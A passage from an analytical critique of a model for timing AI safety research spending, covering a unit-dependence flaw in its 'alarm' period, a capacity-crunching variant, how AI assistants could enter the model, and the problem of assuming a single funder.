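The alarm has a more basic fault. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, reviewed the model and noticed that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm seemed to depend on the user's unit of money. Cook later credited him with finding the fault and called the implementation "subtly problematic".

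The cause is the change of exponent. Take spending of $100 million a year:

| Unit of money | Research per year, exponent 0.3 | Research per year, exponent 0.05 | Implied late multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 251 | 2.51 | 0.01 |
| Thousands of dollars | 31.6 | 1.78 | 0.06 |
| Millions of dollars | 3.98 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.78 |

The modelled productivity of work during the alarm depends on the unit of money. The same spending is about a third as productive as ordinary work when counted in millions and nearly twice as productive when counted in billions, because a smaller exponent lowers the output of any sum above one unit and raises the output of any sum below one. In the six-month example, the alarm adds 0.7% to the research stock if the user counts in dollars, 7% in millions and 21% in billions.

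As a remedy, Cook proposes keeping the same exponent throughout and multiplying late output by a constant k, the late multiplier, so that spending x buys x^η of research before the alarm and k × x^η during it. The unit then cancels when a user compares the two periods. A planner can set k below one if they believe that late work suffers from panic, or above one if they expect capable assistants.

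That repair doesn't deal with α, which also changes from 0 to 0.3 for research when the alarm begins. The stock R itself depends on the unit of money, so R^0.3 does too. At η = 0.3, going from billions to millions would still make the alarm period 1.86 times as productive relative to ordinary research. A modeller can avoid this by dividing R by today's stock R₀, which gives

R_end^(1−α) = R_start^(1−α) + (1 − α) × k × y_R^η × T_FA / R₀^α.

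Then k describes late research by a field that knows as much as today's.

Cook gave two reasons for thinking that the error did not undermine the headline results. They assume no spending after an alarm, and he had measured money in millions, with a starting budget in the thousands of millions, so the smaller exponents at least lowered late output as he intended. The first reason holds for the spending rates in the table of schedules. The second establishes only the direction of the effect, because its size still depends on the unit. The figures of 36% and 56% rely on alarm spending, and Cook wrote that he had not computed corrected results, so they shouldn't be used as estimates of the value of a warning.

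The fraction f is the expected share of her money that the funder can spend, so it combines how much she can spend with whether she can spend at all. Suppose she has a 20% chance of being able to spend half her money and an 80% chance of being able to spend none. The expected share is 0.1, as in Cook's guess, but at η = 0.3 spending 10% for certain buys 3.1 times as much research as the gamble does on average, and at η = 0.05 it buys 4.6 times as much. The modeller should therefore calculate the chance of success separately with and without a usable alarm, and weight the two results by q and 1 − q.

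A low f also makes saving for the alarm expensive. With their $4 billion, f = 0.1 and ordinary research spending of $200 million a year, the funder would spend twice as fast on research during the alarm and leave nine-tenths of every saved dollar unspent. Ignoring growth and decay, saving a dollar for the alarm then beats spending it now only if k exceeds 10 × 2^0.7, or about 16.

### Capacity that grows until people use it

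Cook and Corlouer built an alternate model for individuals and teams, whose main resource isn't money. Capacity K stands for whatever grows when people invest in it, such as skills, staff, trust and some kinds of knowledge. Using up capacity to do immediately helpful work is what they call crunching. That work includes putting safety ideas into practice on current systems, or asking for favours from AI developers and policymakers. With x as the rate of crunching and C as the stock of work that results,

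dK/dt = r(t) × K − x

dC/dt = x^η × c(t) − λ_C × C.

When an alarm sounds, the stock of useful work becomes C + f × K, and the chance of success is again an S-shaped function of that stock.

They guessed that capacity grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later. Direct work loses value at a rate of 0.5 a year, so 61% of it is still useful after one year and 37% after two. The factor c falls no lower than 0.5, a smaller drop than in the main model, because groups compete for influence over AI companies but not for the chance to add safety features to existing systems. They set η to 0.3. In the medium case, using half of all capacity within a year would give a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived then.

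The best plan was to save most capacity until around the time AGI was likely to arrive. With a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, that meant using up to about 3% of capacity a year on direct work, and with a median of 2030, between 5% and 10%.

Crunching also peaked after the single most likely arrival date. This is less strange than it seems, because the log-normal curve peaks long before its median. For the three medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, the curve peaks in about 2024, 2027 and 2033.

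High capacity growth explains most of the waiting. The hazard rate never exceeds 4.5% a year on the curve with the 2040 median, and it peaks at about 10% on the curve with the 2030 median. Capacity growth of at least 20% a year exceeds both rates, so people should keep building under the earlier rule for storable effort. Cook and Corlouer conceded that a curve with more probability in the next few years would lead to more early direct work. Someone whose median estimate for AGI is now about three years away faces a hazard of roughly 23% a year if it is constant, which is too high for capacity growth of 20% to justify waiting.

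Building and using capacity are also harder to separate in practice than in the equations. Cook noted that many crunch-like activities may build capacity too, such as the skills people will need in crunch time. Someone who crunches because she wrongly expects an early arrival may therefore lose less than the model implies.

The alarm in this model has the opposite weakness to the alarm in the main model. The term f × K has no diminishing returns, however short the alarm is, whereas ordinary crunching has an exponent of 0.3. The result again depends on the units. If total capacity counts as one unit, using a tenth of it produces 0.50 units of work over an ordinary year and 0.10 in an alarm. If total capacity counts as 100 units, using a tenth of it produces 2.0 units over the year and 10 in the alarm.

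### AI assistants and other gaps

Cook and Corlouer treated safety research and AI capabilities as independent, but suggested two ways to include AI assistants. A user can make research cheaper over time with a factor like c(t) that rises instead of falling. If she expects a gradual transition in which people can use highly capable AI tools, she can turn on the alarm and give research high returns during the alarm period. Cook and Corlouer expected leaving assistants out to make little difference.

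That expectation is hard to defend for anyone who believes in a large late multiplier. In the example with a research stock of 27, a six-month alarm at the same spending rate adds 11% to the stock with k = 1 and 56% with k = 5, using the corrected returns and α = 0. A steady fall in the price of research matters too. In the special case with a constant hazard, the growth rate of research productivity appears alongside r in the formula. If a dollar buys 20% more research each year, the best research spending rises by 24% a year for as long as that lasts, instead of falling by 5%.

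The alarm is also a generous way to represent assistants, because the funder learns the exact date of arrival. Cook described it as a crude model of automated science that comes directly and predictably before AGI. He added that the model omits labour, so it doesn't capture the rule that a researcher's year can't be saved for later.

Other simplifications also affect the value of late work. The returns exponents stay fixed before the alarm, although Cook and Corlouer thought that grantmakers could improve returns by starting new projects, and that gradual growth might achieve more than sudden growth. Spending also does not affect the arrival date. They suggested letting the alarm last longer when the funder has more influence, which would shift money towards influence. However, they thought funders could do little to delay an early arrival.

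Cook and Corlouer considered the model's treatment of other people's research its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. R changes only through the funder's own spending and the growth or decay of existing research. A modeller could add a term for outside research to the second equation. Cook and Corlouer argued that, as a first approximation, the funder can ignore outside research if there is little of it, and that her schedule doesn't matter if there is a lot. The second claim goes too far, because outside research makes her contribution smaller but she still has to decide when each dollar does most good.

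### One funder or several

Trammell was also unsure whether the assumption of one big funder fits AI safety closely enough. Other models make the same assumption. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety*, for example, all donors to AI safety research choose their spending together, once per decade.

With several funders, each one's best plan depends on what the others will do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies private funders who pay for the same public good but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the impatient funders do all the early spending and leave the late spending to the patient ones.

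Different beliefs about the deadline can have a similar effect. Suppose two funders together hold 100 units of money. One expects AGI soon and wants 80 units spent early, and the other wants only 30. If each has 50, the first spends everything now and the second saves everything, so the early total is 50. If the first has only 20 units, she spends them all now and the second adds ten to reach the 30 that he prefers. If she had saved her money, he would have spent all 30 himself, so her early grants leave him with more money for later without increasing early research.

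Cook accepted this point. He had started the project for funders who work to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, a field with essentially one large funder. He granted that the assumption fits existential risk less well, but thought it worked well enough there because the funders share a goal. The example shows why a shared goal isn't sufficient, since both funders in it want the same outcome and disagree only about the date. A funder who uses the model should at least ask what the others have saved and whether they would change their plans in response to hers.
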